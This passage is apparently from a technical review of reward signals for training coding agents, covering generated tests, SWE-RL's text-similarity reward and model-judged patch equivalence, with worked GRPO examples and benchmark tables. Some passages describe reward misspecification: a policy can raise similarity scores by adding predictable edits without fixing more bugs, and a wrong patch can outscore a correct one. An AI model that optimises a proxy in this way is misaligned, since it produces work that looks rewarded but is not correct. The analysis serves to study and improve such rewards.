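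Even a script that runs the code has been checked only to confirm that its tests reject the original bug and accept the human fix. This doesn't show how the tests treat a different correct fix, or a wrong patch that changes the behaviour in some other way. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a Qwen team paper on rewards for coding agents, says that the SWE-Universe process ensures that a task runs, but not that its tests match its instructions. For example, a test might require a function name that the issue never mentions, and the reference patch would pass because its author chose that name.

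### Training a model to write the missing tests

If a project installs but has no test for a change, a language model could write one. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, trained a model to do this from the issue and the original code alone. They score each generated test by running it on the original code, on the reference patch, and on up to eight other patches that the official tests have already labelled as correct or wrong. From those eight they compute the balanced accuracy,

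$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of correct patches that pass} + \text{share of wrong patches that fail}\right)$$

The reward then has five levels:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test submitted | −0.2 |
| Does not fail on the original code, or does not pass on the reference patch | 0 |
| Both correct, BA below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both correct, BA from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Both correct, BA of 1 | 1.0 |

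Suppose the eight patches are four correct and four wrong ones, and a generated test passes all the correct patches but fails only two of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.75 and it earns 0.2. If it failed three of the wrong ones, it would reach 0.875 and earn 0.5. The upper levels thus reward what the two-version check leaves out, namely how the test treats patches other than the reference. (A test also loses half its reward if the agent took more than eight turns longer than the shortest attempt in its group.)

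Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 5,000 working sessions of a stronger model, then trained it with GRPO for 200 updates. The original model wrote a test that failed before the fix and passed after it for 22.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. That share rose to 39.6% after fine-tuning and 62.2% after reinforcement learning.

They then gave the tests to a separate repair agent, which could revise its patch up to five times when a test failed. The last two columns show resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified:

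| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen model | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official fail-to-pass tests | | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Bad tests led to worse results than no tests, presumably because the agent changed good patches to satisfy them. The trained model's tests helped both repair agents, but the agents still scored about five points lower with those tests than with the official ones.

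These figures measure how well tests work as feedback while an agent works. Another comparison by Tao and colleagues is more relevant to rewards. They trained the repair agent with either a generated test or an official one as feedback, and the resulting agents resolved 70.9% and 72.6% of tasks, respectively. The difference is small, but in both runs a patch also had to pass the full official tests to earn the top rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that generated tests can replace official ones.

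ExecCritic also still needs executable tasks, because its training requires working containers, reference patches and official tests to label the other patches. Once trained, the model could write tests for pull requests that have none, and a pipeline could keep the tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. How well this would work depends heavily on the programming language. After training only on Python, the model wrote valid tests for 66.7% of Rust tasks and 58.3% of C++ tasks, but only 26.1% of C tasks and 2.4% of Java tasks.

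### Where execution is still unavailable

Some software cannot run realistically in one container. Badertdinov and colleagues exclude systems that need several services, an external database or a message queue to run realistically, as much commercial software does. Code that depends on private packages poses a similar problem, because an outsider has the source code but not everything needed to build it.

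For other tasks, the code runs but tests written in advance can't determine whether the work is good. *The Verification Horizon* gives two examples. In web interface tasks, the request covers how the page looks and how it responds to a user, so the Qwen team has an agent try out the page in a live browser. In long projects, the specification leaves many implementation details open and a fixed set of tests can't cover them all, so the team has an agent inspect the finished code and assess it over several rounds. Both methods still run software, but the score depends on a model's judgment.

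The most common case may be old data, where nobody has turned a large set of issues and reference patches into executable tasks. An execution-free reward makes such data usable straight away. In March 2026, Yang and colleagues reused the repair data from the first Nemotron-Cascade. Most of it had no containers, so they had a language model judge the patches. They ran the tests for the agentic stage, whose tasks came with containers.

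## Rewarding similarity to the reference patch

Similarity rewards for repository tasks began with SWE-RL, which Wei and colleagues at Meta released in February 2025 and later published at NeurIPS.

### The scoring rule

The reward has two cases:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is malformed} \\ \text{similarity}(\text{policy's patch},\ \text{reference patch}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

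An answer is malformed if it lacks the reasoning or the search-and-replace edits, or if an edit can't be applied because its search text does not occur in the file. Similarity is never below 0, so a valid patch that has nothing in common with the reference scores one point more than a malformed answer.

That gap matters a lot early in training, because the starting model rarely produced valid edits. Suppose two of 16 rollouts are valid, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.7, and the other 14 score −1. The mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.53. Under GRPO, which Wei and colleagues used, the advantages are:

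- +2.83 for the closer patch
- +2.45 for the other valid patch
- −0.38 for each malformed answer

Training strongly reinforces both valid patches, almost regardless of their quality. The policy first learns to write edits that a program can apply.

Once nearly every answer is valid, the advantages depend mainly on similarity, though a single malformed answer still weakens its effect. If 15 valid patches average 0.6 and one malformed answer scores −1, the standard deviation is at least about 0.38, and a difference of 0.1 in similarity changes the advantage by about 0.26. If all 16 patches are valid and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same difference changes the advantage by 1.

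### How the matcher works

The similarity comes from `SequenceMatcher`, a class in `difflib`, which is part of Python's standard library. It compares two strings in four steps:

1. Find the longest block of consecutive characters that occurs in both strings. If several blocks are equally long, take the one that starts earliest in the first string.
2. Do the same with the text to the left of the block in both strings, and again with the text to the right.
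3. Continue until the remaining pieces have nothing in common.
4. Add up the lengths of all the matched blocks to get $M$, and divide by the combined length $T$ of the two strings:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Identical strings get a ratio of 1, and strings without a common character get 0.

The documentation for an Elixir version of `difflib` (HexDocs, 2024) compares the strings "qabxcd" and "abycdf". The longest common blocks are "ab" and "cd", with two characters each, and the matcher takes "ab" because it comes first. To the left of "ab", the first string has a "q" and the second has nothing. To the right, "xcd" and "ycdf" share "cd". So $M$ is 4, $T$ is 12, and the ratio is about 0.67.

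Matched blocks have to appear in the same order in both strings. If two patches contain the same two functions in opposite order, only one counts as a match. The matcher also keeps each block it selects, even if a different choice would lead to a better overall match, so the score can depend on which string comes first. For example, comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, but the reverse order gives 0.5. This effect is probably small for two long patches that share large blocks.

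By default, the matcher in *difflib* treats an item as junk if it makes up more than 1% of a sequence of at least 200 items, according to the documentation. This rule is meant for items such as blank lines in a list of lines. But in a character-by-character comparison of patches, most common letters exceed 1%, so the matcher would ignore much of the text when looking for blocks, which could spoil the reward. The SWE-RL code turns the rule off, and any reimplementation of the reward has to do the same. The matcher's worst-case running time grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length of both patches can quadruple it.

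### What the released code compares

Wei and colleagues released three versions of the reward function: one for search-and-replace edits (the version used in the paper), one for ready-made diffs, and a general one for any editing format. The first applies the policy's edits to the original files and computes a diff between the originals and the result. It computes a diff for the reference in the same way, then runs the matcher on the two diffs.

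The reward therefore depends on the resulting change and not on how the policy expressed it. In the example that comes with the code, the task is to add type hints to the first line of this function:

```python
def sort_list(lst):
    return sorted(lst)
```

The reference patch changes the line to `def sort_list(lst: list[int]) -> list[int]:`. The policy's answer replaces only that line, while the function receives the reference as the complete new file. The two diffs are identical, so the reward is 1.0.

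Now suppose the policy had written `def sort_list(lst: list) -> list:` instead. A diff consists of a line giving the position, the removed line, the added line and some unchanged lines around them. For this file, the reference diff has 105 characters and the policy's has 95. The matcher finds three blocks:

| Matched block | Characters |
|---|---|
| From the start of the diff to the first `list` in the added line | 61 |
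| From the final colon of the added line to the end of the diff | 25 |
| `) -> list` | 9 |

All 95 characters of the policy's diff match, so the reward is $2 \times 95 / 200 = 0.95$.

Much of that score comes from text that would match whatever the policy wrote on the new line. The position line, the removed line and the unchanged line contribute 61 characters. A patch whose new line was as long as the reference's but shared only the leading plus sign would still score 0.59, so a similarity of 0.6 doesn't mean that a patch is 60% correct. The matching text does little harm by itself, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes any amount that every rollout receives.

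For patches that touch several files, the code scores each file separately and averages over every file that either patch changes. A file changed by only one patch scores 0. If the policy reproduces a one-file reference exactly but also edits a second file, its reward is $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. It also gets 0.5 if the reference changes two files and the policy reproduces one exactly but leaves the other unchanged. Every file has the same weight, so a one-line change to a settings file counts as much as a hundred-line fix.

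Wei and colleagues caution that they restructured the code before releasing it and that it may differ from the version they used internally.

### From 4.6 million repositories to 51,200 training tasks

Wei and colleagues combined a public log of GitHub activity with copies of 4.6 million repositories to build a dataset of about 24 million pull requests with their issues, discussions and code changes. They left out the repositories that SWE-bench uses, so that the model would not train on projects it would be tested on. They then removed pull requests that were written by bots or had empty or extremely large changes, which left about 11 million.

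The reinforcement learning used only a stricter selection from this pool. Each pull request had to have a linked issue asking for a bug fix and had to change program files. For each pull request, a language model also suggested related files that the developer had not changed, and these went into the prompt as the distractors mentioned earlier.

The team started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model from Meta, and trained it for 1,600 updates. Each update used 32 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. The prompt, reasoning and edits together had to fit into 16,000 tokens, which presumably ruled out tasks with very large files.

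With 32 tasks per update, 1,600 updates cover at most 51,200 tasks, or less than 0.5% of the 11 million. The policy produced about 819,000 rollouts for them. SWE-RL therefore shows that a similarity reward works without test environments, but not that training benefits from millions of tasks. In early 2025, every open collection of executable tasks had far fewer than 51,200, but SWE-Universe now has almost 16 times that number.

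### How much did the model learn about fixing bugs?

The cleanest comparison in the paper isolates the repair step. Each model gets the issue and the files that need changing and writes one patch, and SWE-bench Verified's tests then decide whether it works. Wei and colleagues compared the trained model with the original Llama and with the fine-tuned model described earlier. They also trained a version with an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the policy's patch is identical to the reference, 0 if it is valid but different, and −1 if it is malformed. The last column divides the second figure by the first:

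| Model | Valid edits | Issues resolved | Resolved per valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Original Llama, majority vote over repeated answers | 44.6% | 16.6% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

The similarity reward raised the resolve rate from 5.4% to 34.8%, but a large part of this gain must come from better formatting. The original model failed mostly because it didn't follow the edit format. When it did produce a valid edit, it resolved the issue 44% of the time, more often than the trained model. Those issues were probably easier than average, so this doesn't mean that training made the model worse at repair.

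The exact-match run gives a better idea of how large that part is. Its average reward stayed close to zero until the end of training because the policy almost never reproduced a developer's patch exactly. Nearly everything it could learn came from the −1 reward for malformed answers. Even so, this model resolved 29.0% of the issues, a gain of 23.6 points, compared with 29.4 points for the similarity-trained model.

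The remaining 5.8 points are the best estimate of what the graded similarity score adds, and the lead over the fine-tuned model is similar, at 5.2 points. Both effects are plausible but uncertain. A lead of 5.2 points is 26 of the 500 issues. The standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the two scores were independent, and it is probably somewhat smaller because both models attempted the same issues. Results also vary between training runs, and there was only one run of each kind.

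The exact-match result also explains why the reward has to be graded. Only one text matches the reference exactly, so an all-or-nothing comparison leaves almost every group without a success. Rewarding partial similarity gives the policy something to improve on in nearly every group, though a more similar patch may not be better code.

### What went into the 41%

SWE-RL is best known for resolving 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2025 this was the highest reported score for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues described it as comparable to leading proprietary models such as GPT-4o. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because DeepSWE, a model less than half the size, reached 42% in July 2025 with one attempt per issue.

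SWE-RL's score required far more than one attempt. The model worked inside Agentless Mini, a simplified version of the Agentless pipeline, which proceeds as follows:

1. The model picks the files that probably need changing, based on the repository's file structure.
2. It writes 500 patches, with the complete contents of those files in the prompt.
3. It writes tests that should reproduce the bug.
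4. The pipeline runs these tests and the project's existing tests on the patches, ranks the patches by the results and submits the best one.

The number of patches makes a considerable difference:

| Patches per issue | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 33.6% |
| 160 | 40.0% |
| 500 | 41.0% |

Generating more tests helped too. It raised the score from 38.8% to 41.0%, with no further gain beyond 20 tests.

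The 41.0% result therefore depended on running code, even though the training did not. Ranking the patches requires an installed copy of the project, which the similarity reward was supposed to make unnecessary. This is no problem on a benchmark that supplies containers, but if nobody can install a project, a user would have to pick a patch some other way. The 34.8% result is a better guide to the model's performance in that case, though even that figure assumes that someone has already found the right files.

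The 41.0% also can't be credited to the reward alone. The published comparison is with other teams' systems, which use different scaffolds and numbers of samples. It does not include the original Llama or the fine-tuned Llama, each run with 500 patches and the same ranking. It does count in the training's favor that the model still picked files and wrote tests well enough for the pipeline to work, even though the reward covered only repair.

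### Effects outside bug fixing

Wei and colleagues also tested the three models on benchmarks unrelated to GitHub issues. In HumanEval+ the model writes short functions, and in BigCodeBench-Hard it writes programs that use software libraries. In CRUXEval it works out the input or output of a given function without running it. MATH contains competition math problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects.

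| Benchmark | Original Llama | Fine-tuned | Similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, from an instruction | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completing code | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 |
| CRUXEval, finding the input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, finding the output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
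| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The model trained with the similarity reward does at least as well as the original model in every row. This counts in the method's favor, because training on a narrow task often damages other abilities. The fine-tuned model, by comparison, got worse in five of the eight rows.

The evidence that bug fixing taught the model to reason in general is weaker. The model's math score rose 10.5 points under strict grading but only 2.8 when the grader accepted answers in other formats, so about three quarters of the gain came from following the requested answer format. The 3.7-point gain on HumanEval+ amounts to six of 164 problems, and the two BigCodeBench scores barely changed.

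The CRUXEval gains of 11.1 and 13.6 points are too large to dismiss in this way. But the fine-tuned model gained 7.9 and 13.2 points on the same tests without any similarity reward. Training gave both models practice in writing out their reasoning about code before answering, which may explain the gains. The paper includes examples in which the RL-trained model questions its first idea, considers alternatives or splits a problem into parts, on mathematics as well as on code. Running the exact-match model on the same benchmarks would show how much of the gains depends on the similarity score and how much on practice in writing out reasoning.

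### Known limits

Wei and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The most important is that the reward compares the text of patches rather than what the code does, which may discourage the policy from exploring a different fix that works equally well. The other weaknesses are in the pipeline, which picks files from the repository's structure alone, with little context. It also splits the work into separate steps, so the model can't learn from the consequences of its edits. Finally, it needs many samples to perform at its best.

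To avoid splitting the task into steps, they proposed training an agent that interacts with the repository. Much of the field has trained such agents, including Together AI with DeepSWE. These agents already work in containers, so using a similarity reward instead of running tests saves little. Some developers who still wanted to avoid running tests used trained models as judges, as Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) did for software agents in *SWE-RM*.

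### Later versions of the reward

Text similarity survived mostly as one ingredient among others, especially in the repair of security vulnerabilities. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) presents SeCuRepair, which first fine-tunes a model and then rewards it for similarity to the human fix at three levels:

- The text. The measure is BLEU, originally a score for machine translation. It computes what share of the short token sequences in the policy's patch also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of patches that are too short.
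- The grammatical structure. The measure is the same share of syntax subtrees that PPOCoder used.
- The behaviour, approximated by comparing the order in which statements can run and the way data moves between them.

The subtree measure divides by the number of subtrees in the reference only:

$$\text{Sim}_{\text{AST}} = \frac{|S(\text{policy}) \cap S(\text{reference})|}{|S(\text{reference})|}$$

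Superfluous code therefore doesn't lower the score at this level, as long as the reference's structure appears somewhere in the generated code. BLEU partly compensates, since superfluous code reduces the share of matching sequences. With SWE-RL's ratio, every extra character increases $T$ and lowers the score.

For the third level, SeCuRepair does not use the obvious measure, graph edit distance (the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other), because it takes too long to compute during training. The reward is computed without running any code and uses one human patch as the standard, so a fix with a different structure loses points at all three levels.

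According to *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025), the reward for Vul-R2, a system for C and C++ code, combines a language model's assessment of whether the patch fixes the vulnerability, the patch's similarity to the reference, and a small reward for correct formatting.

When Wang and colleagues developed the repair stage of Nemotron-Cascade, they trained the same model once with a text-similarity reward like SWE-RL's and once with a reward based on a language model's judgment of whether the generated patch was equivalent to the reference. Both rewards generally improved repair, but the language model's judgment worked better, and they used it for the final model.

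## Why a similar patch need not be a correct one

A similarity reward never checks whether a patch works. The case for using it anyway rests on three assumptions:

1. The reference patch is correct.
2. Other correct patches resemble it.
3. When a policy makes several attempts at a task, the attempts closer to the reference are better.

GRPO compares only attempts at the same task, so training depends directly on the third assumption. The first two are the reasons for believing the third.

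### What the reference patch contains

SWE-bench's reference patches have at least passed the tests for their tasks, but the only evidence that those in SWE-RL's training data are correct is that a project merged them. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that human authorship does not establish that a patch is correct. They cite a study in which novice programmers wrote patches that fitted the given tests but did not generalise. Merged fixes are probably more reliable than those novice patches.

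Unrelated edits are a bigger worry. Wei and colleagues used the complete change from each pull request as the reference. They filtered out some pull requests, such as those that changed only version numbers, but tolerated some noise to keep as many good ones as possible. If a developer fixed a bug and renamed a few variables in the same pull request, the reference contains both changes.

Suppose the reference diff has 600 characters, and 200 of them come from the renaming. A policy that reproduces the fix exactly but leaves the names alone gets a similarity score of $2 \times 400 / (600 + 400) = 0.8$. This does little harm if every attempt misses the renaming, because all the attempts lose about the same amount. But some extra edits are easy to predict. Developers often add a comment or documentation along with a fix, and a policy that learns to do the same can get closer to the reference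 without fixing more bugs.

### How much working patches differ from the reference

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, had four models attempt 339 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench-Live, a collection of newer issues. They took the patches that passed the tests and compared them with the reference, ignoring comments, documentation and formatting. This is the share of passing patches that were identical to the reference:

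| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 26% |
| GPT 5.6 | 40% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 40% | 56% |

*Decided or Open?* (2026) notes that language models often regenerate the developer's fix exactly. But in seven of the eight cases, most passing patches differed from the reference. In 11% of the tasks, all four models passed with patches that differed from the reference and from each other.

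These figures may overstate the resemblance. Peng and colleagues kept only tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, which probably favours small fixes, and the models may have seen some of the SWE-bench fixes in training. But some of the differing patches may be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used extra generated tests to find passing patches that behave differently from the reference, some of them incorrect.

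Security fixes can look much less like their references. In *AgenticRepair* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a team of GPT-5.2 agents were given 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs to repair. They submitted 298 patches, none identical to the reference. Line overlap, the number of changed lines that both patches share divided by the number that occur in either, had a mean of 0.12 and a median of 0.09. The same measure for changed files averaged 0.58.

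Not all of these patches worked. In 220 cases the patched program compiled, ran normally on the input that had exposed the flaw, and triggered no memory error. Another 53 patches could not be applied, and 25 failed the check. Fu and colleagues do not give the overlap separately for working patches, but the overall mean limits how high it can be. Even if the 78 failed patches had no line in common with the reference, the working ones would average only

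$$\frac{298 \times 0.1177}{220} \approx 0.16$$

By the same reasoning, the file overlap of the working patches must average between 0.44 and 0.79. So the agents often fixed the flaw in the same file as the developer but with mostly different lines. (Line overlap is a strict measure, because a single different character makes the whole line count as different. SWE-RL's character matcher would give higher scores.)

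How closely a correct patch resembles the reference depends heavily on the task. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed in syntax from the developer's, and some of those 45 changed a different part of the program than the developer did.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* that similarity scoring fails every valid solution that looks different from the reference patch. This overstates the problem for a graded reward, which only gives such a solution a lower score. Under GRPO, however, a lower score can be enough to train the policy away from that solution.

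### A wrong patch that beats a correct one

Suppose a program should stop once a counter `n` reaches `limit`, and the reference patch changes the condition to `if n >= limit:`. One attempt writes `if n > limit:`, which stops too late. Another writes `if not n < limit:`, which is clumsier but behaves like the reference for ordinary numbers.

The wrong line omits one of the reference's 14 characters. All 13 of its characters match, so its similarity is $2 \times 13 / (14 + 13) = 26/27 \approx 0.96$. The correct line has 17 characters, of which 12 match: `if n`, a space, and `limit:` with the space before it. Its similarity is $2 \times 12 / (14 + 17) = 24/31 \approx 0.77$.

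If these two attempts form a GRPO group, the mean is 0.87 and both scores are equally far from it. The wrong line gets an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1. Adding an exact copy of the reference to the group doesn't change who wins:

| Attempt | Works? | Similarity | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if n >= limit:` | yes | 1.00 | +0.89 |
| `if n > limit:` | no | 0.96 | +0.51 |
| `if not n < limit:` | yes | 0.77 | −1.40 |

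The update makes the bug more likely and one of the two correct answers less likely.

The unchanged lines in a real diff raise all of these scores. With 200 characters of shared text, the wrong line scores 0.998 and the clumsy one scores 0.984. The gap between them shrinks from 0.19 to 0.014, but GRPO rescales it, so the three advantages hardly change (+0.86, +0.54 and −1.40).

When so little separates the attempts, harmless differences matter a lot. If the policy copied the reference exactly but added a 20-character comment, with the same shared text, it would score 0.955, lower than the line with the bug.

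### BLEU, CodeBLEU and the unchanged copy

Researchers ran into the same problem when they used text similarity to evaluate code models. Many early studies used BLEU, the translation score that SeCuRepair later included in its reward. *CodeBLEU* (2020) criticised BLEU for ignoring the grammar and logic of code, and added comparisons of syntax trees and data flow. It also rejected exact match as too strict and code execution as impractical in many settings.

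*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (2022) cites three studies from 2021 that found a low correlation between BLEU and correctness. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) checked 100 programs that ChatGPT had written from descriptions and found that only 31 behaved like the reference. It concluded that a higher CodeBLEU score does not necessarily mean equivalent behaviour. In experiments on translating compiled programs, *Beyond BLEU* (2026) found that programs scoring above 0.9 frequently failed, while programs below 0.7 often worked.

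Similarity scores can also mislead in bug fixing because the buggy code is already very similar to the fixed code. In *FixEval* (2022), copying the buggy program unchanged gave the best scores on measures that count matching token sequences. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (Nepal, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) found the same with CodeBLEU on 203 vulnerable C and C++ functions. An unchanged copy scored 0.775, while the three models tested averaged between 0.46 and 0.68.

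SWE-RL avoids this problem by comparing diffs instead of whole files, so a policy gets no credit for leaving the code unchanged. But comparing edits still doesn't show whether an edit works. Nepal and colleagues tried a score that counts only the tokens in added and removed lines. An unchanged copy scored 0, as intended, but a function whose body they had replaced with a bare `return 0` averaged 0.22, within the range of averages for the models' real attempts (0.21 to 0.28). Nepal and colleagues recommend the score only as a first screen that takes little compute.

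Similarity scores can mislead partly because a diff also lists the removed lines. Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, show that two patches can score well because they delete the same code, even if they replace it with completely different code. They also measured how well several scores predict test results, using 26,568 attempts to repair short buggy programs. The attempts came from nine models, ranging from a small open one to Claude Sonnet 4, and 45% passed.

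BLEU, CodeBLEU and a similarity based on edit distance each had a correlation of about 0.5 with passing the tests. If the scores were normally distributed, a random passing attempt would score higher than a random failing one about four times in five. When Gruzinov and colleagues added a long stretch of identical text to every program, the correlation for edit distance fell to 0.40. Their own measure, which first removes the text shared by the original, the reference and the attempt, had a correlation of 0.64 with or without the added text.

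So similarity carries information about correctness, at least for small repairs. But these correlations pool many tasks and models of very different strength. Weak models probably produce many attempts that are both wrong and far from the reference, which would raise the correlation. In a GRPO group, one policy makes all the attempts at one task, so similarity may be a much weaker predictor of which attempts work.

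### What similarity gets right

The similarity reward does not have to rank every pair of patches correctly. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ attempts in a group are correct. Let $\mu_c$ be the average similarity of the correct attempts, $\mu_w$ that of the wrong ones, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the scores. The advantages of the correct attempts then add up to

$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G} \cdot \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma}$$

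This sum is positive whenever the correct attempts are closer to the reference on average than the wrong ones. In the group of three above, it is −0.51 because the only wrong attempt closely resembled the reference. If that attempt had edited an unrelated function and scored 0.3, the sum would be positive, and even the clumsy correct line would get an advantage of +0.28.

A similarity reward should therefore work best when wrong attempts are far from the reference patch. It can teach the policy to edit the right file and roughly the right place, and the file overlap in AgenticRepair suggests that working patches often share that much with the reference. As the policy improves, more of its remaining mistakes are likely to be near misses, which the reward handles badly. Very low scores also help little, as Wang and colleagues found when training with text similarity.

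The similarity reward is also graded, which gave it an edge over exact match in SWE-RL. Graded feedback can help even when tests are available, if the policy rarely passes them. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared rewards on two diffusion language models, which fill in a masked program over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The test reward was the share of tests passed. The similarity reward combined matching token sequences with matching syntax. A third reward only checked that the answer contained code that a program could extract. The table shows the percentage of problems for which three out of three samples passed:

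| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |
| Extractable code only | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |

The similarity reward beat the test reward in three of the four columns. But the reward for extractable code, which contains no information about the solution, did about as well, so most of the advantage over tests can't come from resemblance to the reference patch.

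Ouyang and colleagues also divided the training problems by difficulty. Similarity was most useful on the easy problems, where it gave the best HumanEval score of any single reward. This may be because easy problems have fewer natural solutions, so a correct program is more likely to look like the reference. On the hard problems, a static checker, which looks for likely defects without running the program, did better than similarity or tests.

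For repository tasks, Masud and colleagues recommend tests as the main reward wherever they can run, with similarity only as an auxiliary signal.

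## Rewards from models that judge patches without running tests

A language model can recognise that `if not n < limit:` and `if n >= limit:` do the same thing for ordinary numbers, which a text comparison can't. Several teams have therefore replaced the text comparison with a model's judgement. This keeps the main advantage of similarity rewards, which is that nobody has to install the project, but the model's judgement can be wrong.

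The approaches differ mainly in what the judging model gets to read:

- An equivalence judge reads the policy's patch and the reference patch, and decides whether they do the same thing. This gives the judged-equivalence reward.
- A learned reward model reads the patch, sometimes with the whole rollout that led to it, and estimates whether it solves the issue. It doesn't need a reference patch, so it also works on issues that nobody has fixed yet.
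- A test simulator reads the patch together with the code of the tests, and predicts what the tests would report.

### Asking whether two patches do the same thing

In the repository stage of Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues used this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the patch matches the reference patch exactly} \\ 0 & \text{if it leaves the code unchanged} \\ -1 & \text{if it cannot be parsed} \\ P(\text{YES}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

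The judge is Kimi-Dev-72B, an open model for software tasks. It gets a yes-or-no question about whether the two patches are equivalent, and $P(\text{YES})$ is the probability it assigns to the token "YES". Because the reward uses this probability instead of the answer, a patch scored 0.9 gets a higher reward than one scored 0.6, even though the judge would answer "YES" to both. GRPO ignores the scale of such differences, so if all the patches in a group are correct and the judge scores them between 0.95 and 0.99, the policy still learns to prefer the ones at 0.99.

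This stage raised the resolve rates of three models on SWE-bench Verified from 33.3% to 38.5%, 31.6% to 37.2%, and 39.6% to 43.1%. Scores in other domains barely changed. To test how much the choice of reward mattered, Wang and colleagues trained an intermediate 14-billion-parameter model with each of two rewards, text similarity and judged equivalence, using eight rollouts per task. They also tried each reward with a cut-off that set scores below 0.5 to zero.

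They evaluated every model twice, once with the files that need changing in the prompt and once with four files that a retrieval step had picked. The averages below are over four attempts per task:

| Reward | Correct files, average | Correct files, pass@4 | Retrieved files, average | Retrieved files, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.7 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Text similarity | 42.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
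| Text similarity, cut-off | 42.8 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Judged equivalence | 43.0 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| Judged equivalence, cut-off | 42.9 | 57.0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |

Judged equivalence scores slightly higher in both settings. When the better versions of each reward are compared, its lead is 0.2 points with the correct files, or one task out of 500, and 0.7 points with retrieved files. Sampling noise alone should give such a difference a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, judging from the distance between the averages and the pass@4 scores. Differences between training runs add to this noise. When Wang and colleagues varied only the maximum prompt length in training, the average with the correct files ranged from 42.8% to 44.1%, a wider spread than between any two trained models in the table.

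So the experiment is only weak evidence that a judge beats text similarity. With retrieved files, text similarity produced most of the improvement, 2.4 to 2.8 of the 3.5 points. A run that rewarded only valid edits would have been useful, because that part of the reward accounted for most of the gain in SWE-RL. But Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned their model on repair tasks, so it probably had less left to learn about the format.

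The cut-off is based on the idea that a low similarity score means little. If all eight patches in a group are wrong, four with a similarity of 0.2 and four with 0.4, GRPO without the cut-off gives them advantages of −1 and +1, as if half of them had solved the task. With the cut-off, all eight score 0 and the group has no effect. Wang and colleagues found that the cut-off helped text similarity but not the judge, and concluded that the judge's low scores carry useful information. This is plausible, but the average resolve rates differ by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, which is too little to establish it. They used the judge without a cut-off for the final models.

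For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues changed the judge to GPT-OSS-120B and applied the threshold to whole groups. If no patch for a task scored above 0.5, they left the task out of the update, because such tasks made training less stable and less effective. Each update used 128 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and training usually converged within 40 to 50 updates:

| | Fixed pipeline, average | Fixed pipeline, pass@4 | OpenHands agent, average | OpenHands agent, pass@4 |
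|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stage | 41.9 | 55.2 | 49.8 | 64.2 |
| After the stage | 44.3 | 57.4 | 50.8 | 65.0 |

Yang and colleagues take the right-hand columns as a sign that practice writing repairs also helps an agent that has to find the fault itself. This is uncertain because the 1.0-point gain is about the size of the sampling noise. The 2.4-point gain in the pipeline is more convincing. The pipeline is also closest to the training setup, in which the model received the files and wrote a repair.

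### Paying half for compiling and half for equivalence

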